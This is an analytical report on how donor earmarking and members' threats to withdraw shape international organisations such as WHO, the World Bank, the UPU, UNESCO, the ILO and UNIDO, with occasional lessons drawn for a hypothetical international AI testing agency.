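Evaluators rated the lenders' performance about 0.06 points lower on earmarked projects than on core-funded ones, which is equivalent to marking one earmarked project in 16 down by a single point. Supervision costs differed much more. At the World Bank, the only lender with cost data, earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise as comparable core-funded ones.

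The performance result was statistically significant at only two of the five lenders, the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The World Bank supplied 6,246 of the projects, more than four-fifths of the total, while the Caribbean bank supplied 14. At IFAD, earmarked projects scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Heinzel and colleagues also found no significant effect of earmarking on whether projects achieved their stated objectives.

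This comparison could mislead if donors earmark money for projects they favor that would have gone badly whoever paid for them. The researchers therefore used differences in how much donors like each type of World Bank loan. When a type is popular with donors in a given year, a project of that type is more likely to be earmarked for reasons unrelated to its own merits. With this method, called instrumental variables, the estimated performance gap rose from 0.07 to 0.47 points.

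The larger figure is somewhat doubtful because the same method gives a result for supervision costs that is hard to believe. The coefficient is 3.06 on a logarithmic scale, which implies that earmarked projects cost about 21 times as much to supervise (e^3.06 ≈ 21). That estimate is also imprecise. The simple comparison is probably more reliable, even though it can't fully rule out the pet-project problem.

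Donors' reporting requirements are a likely reason for the extra cost. Iwunna and colleagues counted 1,300 separate agreements that WHO signed in 2021 for voluntary contributions to its programme. Officials at the food agencies complain that donors want separate accounts, different deadlines and their own measures of success, and that small gifts need much the same paperwork as large ones. Heinzel and colleagues found no loss of performance in World Bank projects that donors financed jointly without a trust fund, although costs still rose.

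The World Bank seems able to offset some of the damage by assigning more staff to earmarked projects. An AI agency with a few dozen skilled testers would find this harder, because the people best able to write a donor's technical report would often be those same testers.

### Would the agenda have been different anyway?

All of this evidence is consistent with earmarks changing an agency's agenda, but much of it is also consistent with two more benign explanations. Donors may be paying for priorities that the members already hold, or earmarked money may add to core funding, so that the favoured work grows without other work shrinking.

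Many writers on WHO take it for granted that earmarking changes its agenda. Reddy and colleagues reviewed 56 articles on reforming WHO's finances, and report that some scholars argue that earmarking skews priorities. Clinton and Sridhar say it is "inevitable" that WHO rearranges its priorities to match its funds, and point out that donors earmarked 93 per cent of voluntary money in its 2014–15 budget. That percentage measures how much of the money donors controlled, but not what WHO would have done with the same money and no earmarks.

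Polio supports the view that donors followed an existing priority. The World Health Assembly adopted the goal of eradication in 1988, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative began that year, when there were more than 350,000 cases of paralytic polio (Mbaeyi, Kishore and colleagues, 2026, *Eradicating polio in Pakistan and other countries in the Eastern Mediterranean region*). The Gates Foundation dates from 2000, so it can't have put polio on the agenda. But it may have kept polio near the top for longer than members would have if they had been spending their own money. Confirmed cases of wild polio were down to 12 in 2023, and if the Assembly had had to pay for the last stage out of dues, it might have chosen to spend more on malaria. It might also have kept going, since stopping just short of eradication would waste much of the earlier effort.

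Sridhar tested this more directly by comparing how WHO used its dues-funded regular budget and its gift-funded "extra-budgetary" money in 2008–09. The dollar amounts and the last column below come from applying her percentages to WHO's total budget of $4,227 million.

| Area | Regular budget | Extra-budgetary money | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 25% ($240m) | 60% ($1,960m) | 52% ($2,200m) |
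| Non-communicable disease | 8% ($77m) | 3.9% ($127m) | 4.8% ($204m) |
| Injuries | 4.7% ($45m) | 3.4% ($111m) | 3.7% ($156m) |

Sridhar concludes that the regular budget roughly matched the global burden of disease and that the donors' voluntary money did not. *Recent Shifts in Global Governance* uses the same percentages but judges that even the regular budget gave infectious disease too much, and that the voluntary money was further out of line. If that is right, the members also favored infectious disease too heavily, though less than the donors did.

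Non-communicable disease had a smaller share of the donors' money than of WHO's regular budget, but it got more dollars from donors ($127 million) than from dues ($77 million). Measured by share, gifts pushed it down the agenda, from 8 per cent to under 5, but they also more than doubled the amount of work WHO could afford to do on it.

The comparison may also exaggerate how much members and donors disagreed. If members expected donors to pay for infectious disease, they had good reason to spend their dues on other things, as the AI agency did when it moved its core funding out of cyberattack testing. Without the gifts, members might have spent much more than 25 per cent of the regular budget on infectious disease.

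Over a longer period, earmarked money does seem to have mostly added to core funding rather than replaced it. Heinzel and colleagues found that core funding for development organizations stayed largely stable from 1990 to 2020, while earmarked funding grew from almost nothing to about half of the total. At WHO, Sridhar's totals imply that the regular budget rose from about $843 million in 1998–99 to $960 million in 2008–09, while extra-budgetary funding rose from about $804 million to $3,267 million. Prices rose faster than the regular budget, so core funding shrank somewhat in real terms, but by far less than extra-budgetary funding grew.

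WHO's members froze their dues in real terms from the 1982–83 budget, then stopped adjusting them for inflation in 1993. Voluntary contributions didn't overtake dues until the early 1990s, so they can't have caused the original freeze. They may have made it easier to accept, because a government that sees WHO's total budget growing has less reason to vote for higher dues. This is hard to rule out, since nobody can observe how members would have voted without those contributions.

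Additional money can still reduce an agency's other work if it doesn't cover its own overheads. Suppose an earmarked $10 million project costs an agency $2 million in accounting, office space and management, and the donor pays $700,000 towards that. The other $1.3 million comes out of core funding, so members subsidize the donor's choice. IFAD officials say this happens at their agency. WHO is authorized to charge donors up to 35 per cent for overheads, according to Reddy and colleagues, but raising its charge might send donors elsewhere.

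Better evidence would come from changes in giving that have nothing to do with the agency. If a new government cuts all its foreign aid, an assessor can see what happens to the work its earmarked money used to fund. Members who cared about that work would be expected to move core funding to it or find another donor. If they let the work end although they had core funding to spare, it was probably the donor's priority more than theirs. The cuts to the polio budget from 2026 offer such a test, but the results will be hard to interpret because WHO is also cutting its whole budget after the American exit.

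Dated drafts would also help show whether a donor introduced a topic. The donor probably didn't if the topic was in the secretariat's draft before any donor offered money for it, but probably did if it appeared only after an offer and members had shown no earlier interest. To test whether earmarks displace core funding, researchers could track each donor over time to see whether governments that increase their earmarked gifts cut their unearmarked ones or vote against higher dues. Totals for the whole system can hide this, because one government's increase may offset another's cut.

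The evidence so far shows that donors clearly decide which parts of an approved programme get money first. It also shows that they make the World Bank's work more expensive to supervise. It is much less certain that they change what members would choose to approve.

### Signs of a skewed agenda

The most useful document for judging whether donors are steering a particular agency is a table that compares each line of its approved programme with the money that line received. Few agencies fund every line equally, so a shortfall in one year means little. If the same lines fall short over two or three budgets while others receive more than planned, donors are probably deciding how the agency divides its work.

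A formula based on need is another useful benchmark. *Resource allocation processes at multilateral organizations working in global health* describes how UNICEF divides its core funding among countries according to child mortality, income per head and the number of young children. An assessor could apply the same formula to the earmarked money and see which countries get much more or less than the formula would give them. An AI agency could set its own benchmark by ranking the risks it wants to test for before it seeks funding.

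Each sign below has an innocent explanation that the assessor should check.

| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same programme lines are short of money in several budgets running | Approved budget and yearly financial reports | The agency lacked the staff to do the work |
| The next programme drops or shrinks those lines | Successive drafts and records of board debates | Another organization took the work over |
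| Core funding subsidizes earmarked projects | Overhead rates and actual administrative costs | Members agreed to support the projects |
| Most specialists in a field have contracts that end with one donor's grant | Staff lists by source of funds | The project was always meant to be temporary |
| Donors sit on committees that run the programmes they pay for | Terms of reference for each trust fund | Members without money in the fund have equal seats |
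| A topic enters the programme soon after a donor offers to pay for it | Dates of offers and drafts | An emergency prompted both |

The agency should also keep a record of the gifts it declines and the conditions it persuades donors to drop. Otherwise, if the accepted gifts all fit the approved programme, an assessor can't tell whether the secretariat bargained hard or had rewritten the programme to suit the donors.

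## When a threat to leave gets its way

A government that cannot get what it wants from an agency through funding can threaten to leave. In September 2019, about three weeks before the United States was due to leave the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the union's members gave it most of what it had asked for. In July 2026 the United States warned the UN General Assembly of "consequences" if it reappointed the UN human rights chief, but the Assembly reappointed him by 144 votes to 10. Whether a threat succeeds depends on what each side would lose, whether the members can grant the demand, and whether they believe the government will carry out the threat.

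### What each side would lose

Suppose an agency's rules make one member, country A, pay the others $80 million a year for a shared service. Leaving would end the payments but cost A $50 million a year in other benefits. A would be $30 million a year better off if it left, so the others should take its threat seriously. If those benefits were worth $90 million a year, the threat would be a bluff.

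A's departure would cost the others the $80 million it pays and, say, another $20 million in benefits, or $100 million in total. If they think there is an even chance that A will leave, refusing its demand has an expected cost of $50 million a year. They should therefore refuse to end A's payments altogether, which would cost them $80 million. But they could cut A's payments by $35 million, which is less than the expected cost of refusing. A would then pay $45 million, less than it would lose by leaving, so it would stay.

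This compromise makes sense for the others only if they think the chance of A leaving is above 35 per cent (35 ÷ 100). A government that threatens to leave therefore has good reason to look determined, whether or not it is.

The others also have to consider who will threaten to leave next. If the compromise encourages another member to demand something worth $20 million, its total cost rises to $55 million and refusing A becomes the better choice. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, cite research on Brexit to support this worry, but note that nobody has tested it across many organizations.

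Real governments can't put exact figures on what they would lose by leaving. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that after countries left international organizations (IOs), perceived political risk rose, investor confidence fell, other states became less likely to sign treaties with them, and their chances of winning an elected seat on the UN Security Council fell. Their material losses were small on average, but this probably understates what a typical member would lose, because governments with a lot to lose tend to stay. The Security Council penalty doesn't apply to the United States or China, which have permanent seats.

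Some demands are easier to compromise on than others. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) recounts the history of the International Whaling Commission, which includes both kinds. In 1959, several whaling countries threatened to leave over quotas, which members can raise or lower by any amount. The commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan stayed. The Netherlands left but returned in 1962 after further reforms. In 1982 the commission agreed to a moratorium on whaling, which left much less room for compromise. Canada left that year, and Japan announced its departure in 2018 after many failed attempts to negotiate.

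A formal notice makes a threat to leave more believable because it sets a departure date, usually six months to a year away. Governments that repeatedly threaten to leave and then stay become harder to believe. Some leaders threaten to leave mainly to please voters at home, and the agency may have nothing to offer that would satisfy them.

### How often governments carry out their threats

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected their cases mainly from news archives, because organizations do not report membership changes to any shared register. They added material from the organizations' own archives and counted only bodies with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. They found 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022, or between three and four a year. Good Authority reports that members had withdrawn from 90 of the 534 organizations in the data.

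Threats are much more common than departures. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that "by some calculations" governments do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to withdraw. In a December 2025 interview, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"* (Khan, 2025), Vabulas put the figure at 80 per cent. By either estimate, the share of threats that end in departure (10 or 20 per cent) is well below the 35 per cent at which the members in the example should offer A a compromise. They should therefore be inclined to refuse unless they have particular reasons to think A is serious.

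Governments may follow through on threats to leave more often in some organizations. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found more than 120 threats to leave regional organizations since 1945 and more than 50 actual departures. Governments carried out about 42 per cent of these threats if every departure followed one, and fewer if some states left without threatening first. The organizations include the European Union and West Africa's economic bloc, where membership affects trade and migration far more than it does in most UN agencies, so the 80 to 90 per cent range is probably a better guide for a UN agency.

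None of these figures measures how often threats succeed. A country may stay because the other members gave in, its government was bluffing, or a new government dropped the threat. After President Trump threatened to leave NATO in 2018, other members sped up their plans to spend 2 per cent of national income on defence, and the United States stayed. The members had agreed to that target in 2014, so the threat can explain at most some of the speed-up. Several African governments that threatened to leave the International Criminal Court also stayed. Vabulas told Khan that most of them reversed course either for domestic reasons, such as legal constraints or a change of government, or because of renewed talks with the court.

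News archives also miss threats that governments make in private. If many private threats succeed, researchers will undercount both the threats and the concessions.

Countries are more likely to withdraw if their preferences have moved away from those of other members or if they are losing power relative to others. Researchers judge the shift in preferences mainly by how countries vote at the UN. A country that is losing power has a reason to bargain now because its position will be weaker later. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between withdrawal and populist or nationalist governments.

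A government with few allies seems more likely to threaten to leave, because it has little hope of winning a vote, but less likely to succeed, because few other members want to give it what it demands. According to Good Authority, about two-thirds of withdrawals were meant to negotiate change. In the remaining third, the members that left may have had nothing to bargain over.

In a 2023 paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied when threats to leave achieve reform. They have since called the conditions for success "quite nuanced", and they treat the American threat to the UPU as a clear success.

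### The Universal Postal Union, 2018–2019

When someone in China posts a small packet to the United States, the Chinese post office collects the postage, but the US Postal Service delivers the packet. The Chinese post office pays the Postal Service a fee for delivery, called terminal dues, at rates set by the members of the Universal Postal Union (UPU). Under the rates they agreed in 2016, developed countries paid more than developing ones, and the UPU classed China as developing. Sending a packet of under 4.4 pounds from China to an American address often cost less than sending it within the United States. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, put the cost to the Postal Service at about $500 million a year.

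In August 2018 President Trump signed a memorandum asking for rates that covered the cost of delivery. The UPU's members met soon afterwards but reached no agreement. In mid-October the United States gave one year's notice that it would leave and said it would withdraw the notice if negotiations succeeded.

The United States made an unusually precise demand. It wanted countries to be able to declare their own rates for incoming packets, and it had told the other members which alternatives it could accept. When the members met in Geneva in September 2019, they had three proposals to consider, and a fourth emerged during the meeting.

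| Proposal | Effect on rates | American view |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Keep the existing structure, but raise rates faster and move all countries into a single system in 2020 | "Nonstarter" |
| Option B | Let countries set their own rates from 2020 | Preferred |
| Option C | Raise existing rates faster and phase in self-declared rates between 2021 and 2025 | "Acceptable" |
| Option V | Let the largest importers set their own rates from July 2020, with a later start for a second group | Accepted |

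Under the UPU's rules, members voted first on the proposal furthest from the existing system, which was Option B. They rejected it in a secret ballot by 78 votes to 57, with 9 abstentions. A switch of 11 votes would have given it a majority. Delegates told the trade publication CEP-Research that support was higher than they had expected (*UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues*, 2019). One reason was a South African amendment that would have protected smaller postal operators from steep increases.

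The next day the members delayed their opening session by two hours, met briefly, then adjourned for another four hours to negotiate. Later that day they approved Option V by acclamation, without a counted vote. It let countries that had received more than 75,000 metric tons of letter post in 2018, including the United States, set their own rates from 1 July 2020, according to the Universal Postal Union's *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates* (2019). Supply Chain Dive (2019) reported that a second group of importing countries could do so from January 2021. The United States then withdrew its notice.

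The United States gave up very little. It had to wait about nine months to set its own rates, and it accepted that other countries would not all get the same freedom at once. But it could start earlier than under Option C, which it had already called acceptable. Navarro said the result had "more than achieved" the president's goal.

China gave up much more. A senior Chinese postal official expected the country to pay almost three times as much in terminal dues, though he thought the overall effect would be small because China would also receive more for the mail it delivered. Developing countries with little incoming mail kept some protection from the higher rates. Together, the UPU's members gave up part of their power to set common prices but kept the United States in the system.

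Both sides had reasons to avoid a US withdrawal. Outside the UPU, the United States would have needed separate agreements with other countries to exchange mail, and in September it was still unclear whether it had any. Navarro insisted that leaving would be "seamless". Supply Chain Dive expected the price of shipping into and out of the country to rise whether the United States stayed or left, which made it more attractive to stay and set its own rates. Other members risked disruption to mail going to one of the world's largest markets.

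American dues accounted for little of the United States' leverage over the UPU. The UPU's total revenue in 2023 was $117 million, less than a quarter of what Navarro said the old rates cost the US Postal Service each year. The leverage came mainly from American control over delivery to American addresses. A country with leading AI developers would have similar leverage over an AI agency, because the agency would need access to those developers' models however much the country paid in dues.

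The notice was probably not the only reason the rates changed. The 57 votes for Option B show that many members wanted a similar reform, and the UPU's head, Bishar Hussein, said the agreement had also averted the possible exit of "many other disappointed countries". But the members had settled on the old rates only three years earlier and had failed to agree on new ones before the United States gave notice. Afterwards the UPU fast-tracked the discussions, and in June 2019 its members voted by post to hold a special congress before the American deadline. The notice very likely explains why they acted in 2019 instead of waiting for their next regular congress.

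### Two threats that did not work

The United States also remained a member of the WHO after giving notice in 2020, but for a different reason. In May 2020 President Trump gave the WHO 30 days to commit to major improvements and demanded that it show independence from China. Eleven days later, he announced that the United States was ending the relationship. The government gave formal notice in July, to take effect a year later.

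WHO's members had little to offer in return. They could change a budget or order an inquiry, but they could not know what would convince Washington that the agency was independent of China. They also had good reason to wait, because Joe Biden, Trump's opponent in that year's presidential election, had promised to reverse the decision. Biden withdrew the notice on 20 January 2021, his first day in office.

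The United States gave both WHO and the UPU notice of withdrawal and then stayed, but only the UPU's members met its demands. A count of threats would not show this difference. Waiting did not settle the dispute at WHO, and the United States gave notice again in 2025.

The July 2026 vote was on reappointing Volker Türk as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Türk had criticized Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza, and had called for investigations into deaths in American immigration custody. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a second four-year term for him, starting in October. The United States accused Guterres of rushing the decision and asked for a one-week delay, which the General Assembly refused, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly approves reappointment of Volker Türk as UN human rights chief* (2026).

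Just before the vote, US representative Jeff Bartos told the Assembly that if it went ahead, his government would "immediately reassess our engagement, participation, and funding". The Assembly approved the new term by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions. Reuters' *UN assembly approves four-year extension in mandate of rights chief* (2026) reports that the European Union, China, and African and many Latin American states supported it.

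Russia offered the Assembly a compromise that would have extended Türk's term only until the end of 2026, when Guterres would step down. Russia and Israel argued that the next Secretary-General should choose the human rights chief, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türk's term as UN human rights chief extended despite US warnings*. A large majority rejected the proposal.

A week's delay would have done the Assembly very little harm in itself, so the size of the demand can't explain the refusal. The threat, however, was weak. Bartos did not say what the United States would cut, by how much or when, and he gave the warning too late for serious negotiation. Washington already owed the UN's regular budget about $2 billion in May, so members had less to fear from a threat to withhold money. Giving way might also have suggested that governments could remove a human rights chief who criticized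 them.

The United States still announced a $725 million payment to the UN the following month, with conditions that did not concern Türk. It is unclear whether Washington reduced any other funding because of the vote.

### Influence that needs no threat

These cases may miss most of the influence that governments get from being able to leave. If a secretariat knows that a large contributor would object to a proposal, it may drop the proposal before anyone makes a threat. Public threats would then mostly be those made after quieter pressure had failed, and even an accurate success rate for them would understate governments' influence.

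Carnegie and Clark's (2020) study of World Bank reforms from 1944 to 2018 supports part of this objection. They found that international organizations usually reward the allies of their major stakeholders, but make concessions to other members when the organization is performing badly, to head off unrest or departures. The concessions are good evidence that an organization can respond to the risk of exit before any member leaves. The rewards in normal times are harder to interpret. The United States has the largest share of votes at the World Bank, which may be why its allies do well there, even if nobody fears that it will leave. That explanation would not work at an agency where each member has one vote.

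Governments can also apply pressure without mentioning membership, by withholding dues or earmarking funds. Vabulas told Khan that governments can also place their own officials on an agency's staff or win leadership posts. An official who controls a meeting's agenda can keep a topic off it, so members never vote on the topic and no government has to make a threat over it.

An agency's actions after a powerful member leaves may show how much that member was holding it back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that WHO's members might not have agreed on a pandemic treaty as broad and binding as the one they adopted in 2025 if the United States had still been taking part. This is only suggestive, because the negotiations had begun more than three years earlier and we can't know how they would have ended with the United States present.

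Successive drafts can help reveal this kind of influence too. An AI agency could keep its testers' draft of each test report, the published version, and a record of every change a government requested. Suppose the published reports were consistently milder than the drafts for models from countries that lent the agency its testers, but not for models from elsewhere. Members would then have good evidence of influence, even if no government had ever threatened to leave.

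Even so, agencies do not always give way early. The UPU's members knew what the United States wanted in August 2018 but did not agree to it until they faced a deadline. The General Assembly voted against the American position despite an open threat. Public threats are best treated as a minimum estimate of a government's influence, and the amount of hidden influence will differ from one agency to another.

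### Questions to ask about a new threat

- Can the members meet the demand by voting for a particular text? The UPU's members could vote for a starting date and a tonnage threshold. WHO's members had no vote that would have proved the agency's independence from China.
- How many members already want the same thing? At the UPU, 40 per cent of the countries present voted for the option the United States preferred. In the human rights vote, only 6 per cent of the 167 countries that voted or abstained opposed Türk's new term.
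- What would the government have to give up? The human rights office has no members of its own, so the United States could not leave it without leaving the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council. That made a cut in funding much more likely than a departure.
- Has the government started preparing to leave? Before the UPU vote, the US Postal Service warned some shippers that the rates in their contracts might not hold after 30 September 2019.
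- What could change during the notice period? The American presidential election came four months into the one-year notice to WHO, so members could wait to see who won before making any concession.
- Is the government trying to avoid scrutiny? Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017 after the court began investigating human rights abuses there. If a government threatened to leave an AI agency over a bad test result for one of its own companies' models, the agency could not change the result without giving everyone else a reason to distrust its tests.

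## What happened when large members left UNESCO, the ILO and UNIDO

Most threats to leave are never carried out, but the United States has acted on several. Long before it left WHO, it left UNESCO, the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which helps poorer countries develop industry. All three still exist, though each had to shrink.

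Accounts disagree about the dates because some give the year of the notice and others the year membership ended. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas date the first American exit from UNESCO to 1983, counting from the announcement. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021) dates it to 1984.

| Agency | US notice | Membership ended | Return | US share of dues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | November 1975 | November 1977 | February 1980 | 25% |
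| UNESCO, first exit | December 1983 | December 1984 | 2003 | 25% |
| UNIDO | 1995 | Late 1996 | None | 25% |
| UNESCO, second exit | October 2017 | December 2018 | July 2023 | 22%, unpaid since 2011 |
| UNESCO, third exit | July 2025 | Due 31 December 2026 | | 22% |

The table leaves out UNESCO's worst financial shock, in 2011, because the United States stopped paying that year but remained a member.

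### UNESCO's first loss, 1984 to 2003

The Reagan administration complained that UNESCO had politicized its work, was hostile to free markets and a free press, and had let its budget grow without restraint. Members could have met the last complaint by voting for a smaller budget, but the others were about the agency's general outlook. Britain and Singapore left a year after the United States, and the three departures cost UNESCO nearly 30 per cent of its dues.

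President George W. Bush announced in 2002 that the United States would return to UNESCO because the agency had reformed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas list budget cuts and an overhaul of hiring among the changes that the United States acknowledged. In their 2024 study, they call this a "re-negotiated re-entry", in which a powerful state leaves, the agency reforms and the state comes back.

The dates make it hard to give the exit much credit for the reforms. Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, the Director-General whose management Washington had criticized, left office in 1987, but the United States did not return until 2003. Britain returned in 1997, soon after a Labour government took office. If UNESCO had reformed enough for Britain by then, something other than reform must explain why the United States waited six more years. Part of the explanation is that by 2002 the Bush administration wanted international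 support for the "war on terror" and the coming war in Iraq.

The exits probably caused UNESCO's budget cuts, because they took away nearly 30 per cent of its dues. They are less clearly the cause of the hiring reforms, because the members that stayed also had reason to want a better-run agency. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that exit alone rarely triggers deep change.

### The cut-off of 2011

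American laws from the early 1990s bar the government from funding any UN body that admits Palestine as a full member. UNESCO's members knew this when they voted to admit Palestine in October 2011, by 107 votes to 14 with 52 abstentions. According to BusinessDay, the Obama administration then stopped paying, as the laws required.

The president had no power to waive the law, which made the threat about as credible as a threat can be, but it still failed. Members couldn't compromise with the United States, because a state is either a full member or it isn't. The law also prevented the administration from offering to keep paying in return for a smaller concession.

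The most detailed account of what followed is *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), by an inspector at the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN organizations are managed. It reports that UNESCO lost about $75 million in 2011 and had to cut about $188 million, or 29 per cent, from its 2012–13 budget. UNESCO cut staff, trimmed programmes and postponed or cancelled some planned activities.

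UNESCO had to cut $44 million more than it lost in US dues, which came to about $144 million over two years (22 per cent of $653 million). The extra cut probably covered a shortfall from 2011, when the agency had already planned to spend dues it never received.

Goitsemang's budget figures also show who filled the gap. The third column of the table below is an estimate of the approved dues minus the American share.

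| Two-year budget | Approved dues | Dues from other members | Voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | $653m | $509m | $463m |
| 2012–13 | $653m | $509m | $541m |
| 2014–15 | $653m | $509m | $402m |
| 2016–17 | $667m | $520m | $392m |
| 2018–19 | $595m | $522m | $600m |
| 2020–21 | $535m | $535m | $768m |
| 2022–23 | $535m | $535m | $886m |
| 2024–25 | $685m | $535m | $1,090m |

Other members' dues rose by only 5 per cent in 14 years, well below inflation, and did not fill the gap. Voluntary contributions rose by $78 million in 2012–13, enough to cover about half of the missing American dues, but for the next four years they were lower than before the cut-off. A large increase came only after 2017, when Audrey Azoulay became Director-General. These figures come from approved budgets, so the amounts UNESCO received may have differed.

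Voluntary contributions were also less useful to UNESCO than dues. Donors tightly earmark about 85 per cent of them, and Goitsemang thinks depending on this money has skewed the agency's priorities. Managers told his team that donors' funds now pay for staff and statutory work that dues should cover. Nearly half of UNESCO's workforce are consultants or have service contracts.

The United States probably gave other donors more influence over UNESCO's work by withholding its dues. But this can't be the only cause of the rise in UNESCO's earmarked funding. Earmarking grew across the UN system in these years, most of the rise at UNESCO came long after the cut-off, and the other members could have limited it by voting for higher dues.

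### Leaving in 2018 and returning in 2023

When the United States gave notice again in October 2017, it had paid UNESCO nothing for six years, so its departure did not reduce the agency's income. Leaving stopped its debt to UNESCO from growing, but by then it owed about $612 million, or roughly eight years' dues. UNESCO also stopped approving budgets that included American money it had no prospect of receiving, so approved dues fell from $667 million to $535 million without a matching cut in its work. Israel left at the same time and has not returned.

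In its notice, the United States called for fundamental reform, and that autumn UNESCO's members endorsed 131 of the 134 recommendations of a working group that had reviewed how the General Conference and Executive Board operated. But they had set up the group in 2015, at the General Conference's 38th session, so the notice can't have prompted the review. (Goitsemang dates that session to 2017, but the Conference meets every two years and held its 43rd session in 2025.) Six years without American dues may have made members readier to review the agency, though Goitsemang attributes the reforms to wider concern that its governance was complex and slow to respond.

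The results were mixed. UNESCO now has shorter meetings, standard reports and better online access to documents. Changes to the secretariat's structure were still incomplete in 2021, partly because of resistance within the agency.

The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 under the Biden administration, which cited better management and finances and did not want to leave China to shape UNESCO's global standards. Palestine was still a full member, so the reason for the original funding cut-off remained, and Congress had to waive its ban before the United States could pay again. The change of government in Washington and the rivalry with China seem to explain the return better than anything UNESCO had done.

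UNESCO's members then added the whole American share back into the budget while keeping their own payments the same. The approved dues for 2024–25, $685.4 million, equal the previous budget of $534.6 million divided by 0.78, the share paid by the other members. The larger budget let UNESCO do more, but it also meant the agency would have to cut 22 per cent of its regular budget if the United States left again. UNESCO could have limited that risk by saving some of the returning dues or spending them on one-off projects.

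### Preparing for the end of 2026

Two years after rejoining UNESCO, the United States gave notice of withdrawal for the third time. The State Department again objected to Palestine's membership and also accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes", as reported in WBHM's *U.S. withdraws from U.N. cultural agency over ‘divisive social and cultural causes’*. These were objections more than demands, and UNESCO's members could hardly have satisfied them without expelling Palestine.

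Azoulay replied that the agency was better protected than before. In a statement reprinted in ifeng's *关于美国退出联合国教科文组织的声明*, she said that the United States now provided 8 per cent of UNESCO's total budget, that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018, and that the agency was not considering layoffs at that stage. Smithsonian Magazine puts the expected American contribution for 2025 at $75 million.

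The 8 per cent figure is accurate, but it measures American dues against all of UNESCO's money, including earmarked gifts. On that basis, UNESCO's exposure has fallen from about 13 per cent in 2010–11 to 8 per cent. The 22 per cent usually quoted for 2011 is the American share of dues alone, so comparing it with the 8 per cent makes the improvement look much larger than it was. The American share of dues is still 22 per cent, and dues make up most of UNESCO's core funding.

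UNESCO's internal auditors had criticized the agency for presenting budgets that did not match expected income and for giving the Executive Board no alternatives. For 2026–27 its members approved two figures. A paper by IOC-UNESCO, the agency's ocean commission, describes a ceiling of $610 million and a spending plan of $534.6 million in case the departing members do not pay their 2026 dues. The $75.4 million difference is one year of American dues, so both figures exclude American dues for 2027, and the lower one also excludes them for 2026.

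UNESCO's ocean commission, which coordinates tsunami warning systems, expects $18.4 million under the higher figure and $16.2 million under the lower one, according to IOC-UNESCO's *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027*. These amounts are 13 and 23 per cent less than in 2024–25, close to the cuts of 11 or 22 per cent for UNESCO as a whole. The commission also asked for $1.5 million of the $31 million surplus that UNESCO had to distribute, to spend on ocean observations and tsunami preparedness. Even if it got the full $1.5 million, it would recover less than a third of what it would lose under the lower plan.

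The notice also revived the argument about reform. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* reports that members called for a leaner agency at the Board's October 2025 meeting, and that a significant number of them, including the United Kingdom, Argentina and the African group, wanted no growth in the budget. A new Director-General took office in November and set up a review team in December. UNESCO's *Management Response* describes the resulting programme, UNESCO80, which has already merged the agency's two science departments and will include a review, led by member states, of what UNESCO should concentrate on. The European Union backed the plan in April 2026 (EEAS, *EU Statement on the UNESCO80 Roadmap*).

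Some of this would probably have happened anyway. UNESCO80 is modelled on UN80, a reform of the whole UN system that the Secretary-General proposed in March 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *The United States and United Nations Reform*), four months before the American notice. Goitsemang's inspection had also begun before the notice. The expected loss of money most likely made the reforms faster and deeper.

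Goitsemang is less confident than Azoulay about UNESCO's finances. He expects the exit to destabilize the budget and harm education, heritage protection and work on freedom of expression, where American support has mattered most. It will also leave the agency more dependent on China. If the remaining members' dues stay the same, China's share of the total will rise from 19 per cent to about 24 per cent.

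### The ILO got its member back

The ILO's constitution requires two years' notice of withdrawal. The United States gave notice in November 1975, a few months after the ILO admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger complained that worker and employer delegates from communist countries were not independent of their governments, and that the ILO applied its human rights standards selectively, condemned countries without a proper investigation, and spent too much time on political disputes outside its field.

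The United States paid a quarter of the ILO's budget. After it left in November 1977, the ILO cut its spending by about a fifth and reduced its staff, so other governments covered only a small part of the loss. The United States rejoined in February 1980. President Carter said the ILO had strengthened the independence of its delegates, investigated human rights violations in countries including the Soviet Union, and become less political.

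Carter was president both when the United States left and when it returned, so a change of government can't explain the return. That makes the ILO better evidence than UNESCO that leaving can lead to reform. Most of the American complaints were about procedure, which members could change. The United States was away for just over two years, so the changes followed the exit closely. But Carter had a political interest in presenting the exit as a success, and some of the members that stayed had wanted similar changes.

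### UNIDO kept losing members

UNIDO also reformed after the United States left, but the United States never returned, despite the Director-General's efforts to bring it back. The United States gave notice in 1995, arguing that the agency was ineffective and duplicated the work of others. When it left the following year, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget, cut staff and reorganized. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms, while Denmark and Switzerland pledged substantial extra contributions.

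UNIDO seemed to be recovering for a time, but in 2011 a British review of aid spending judged it poor value for money, and the United Kingdom left at the end of 2012. Eight more states followed, including France, Belgium and Denmark. The United Kingdom had stayed in the 1990s because of the reforms, and Denmark had given extra money, but both left within about 20 years.

Each departure raises the remaining members' shares of the budget, which can encourage more of them to leave. When Britain left UNIDO, its share on the UN scale was 6.6 per cent, but it owed about 9 per cent of UNIDO's dues because the United States, Canada and Australia had already left. If UNIDO had then kept its budget unchanged, the remaining members would have had to pay about 10 per cent more.

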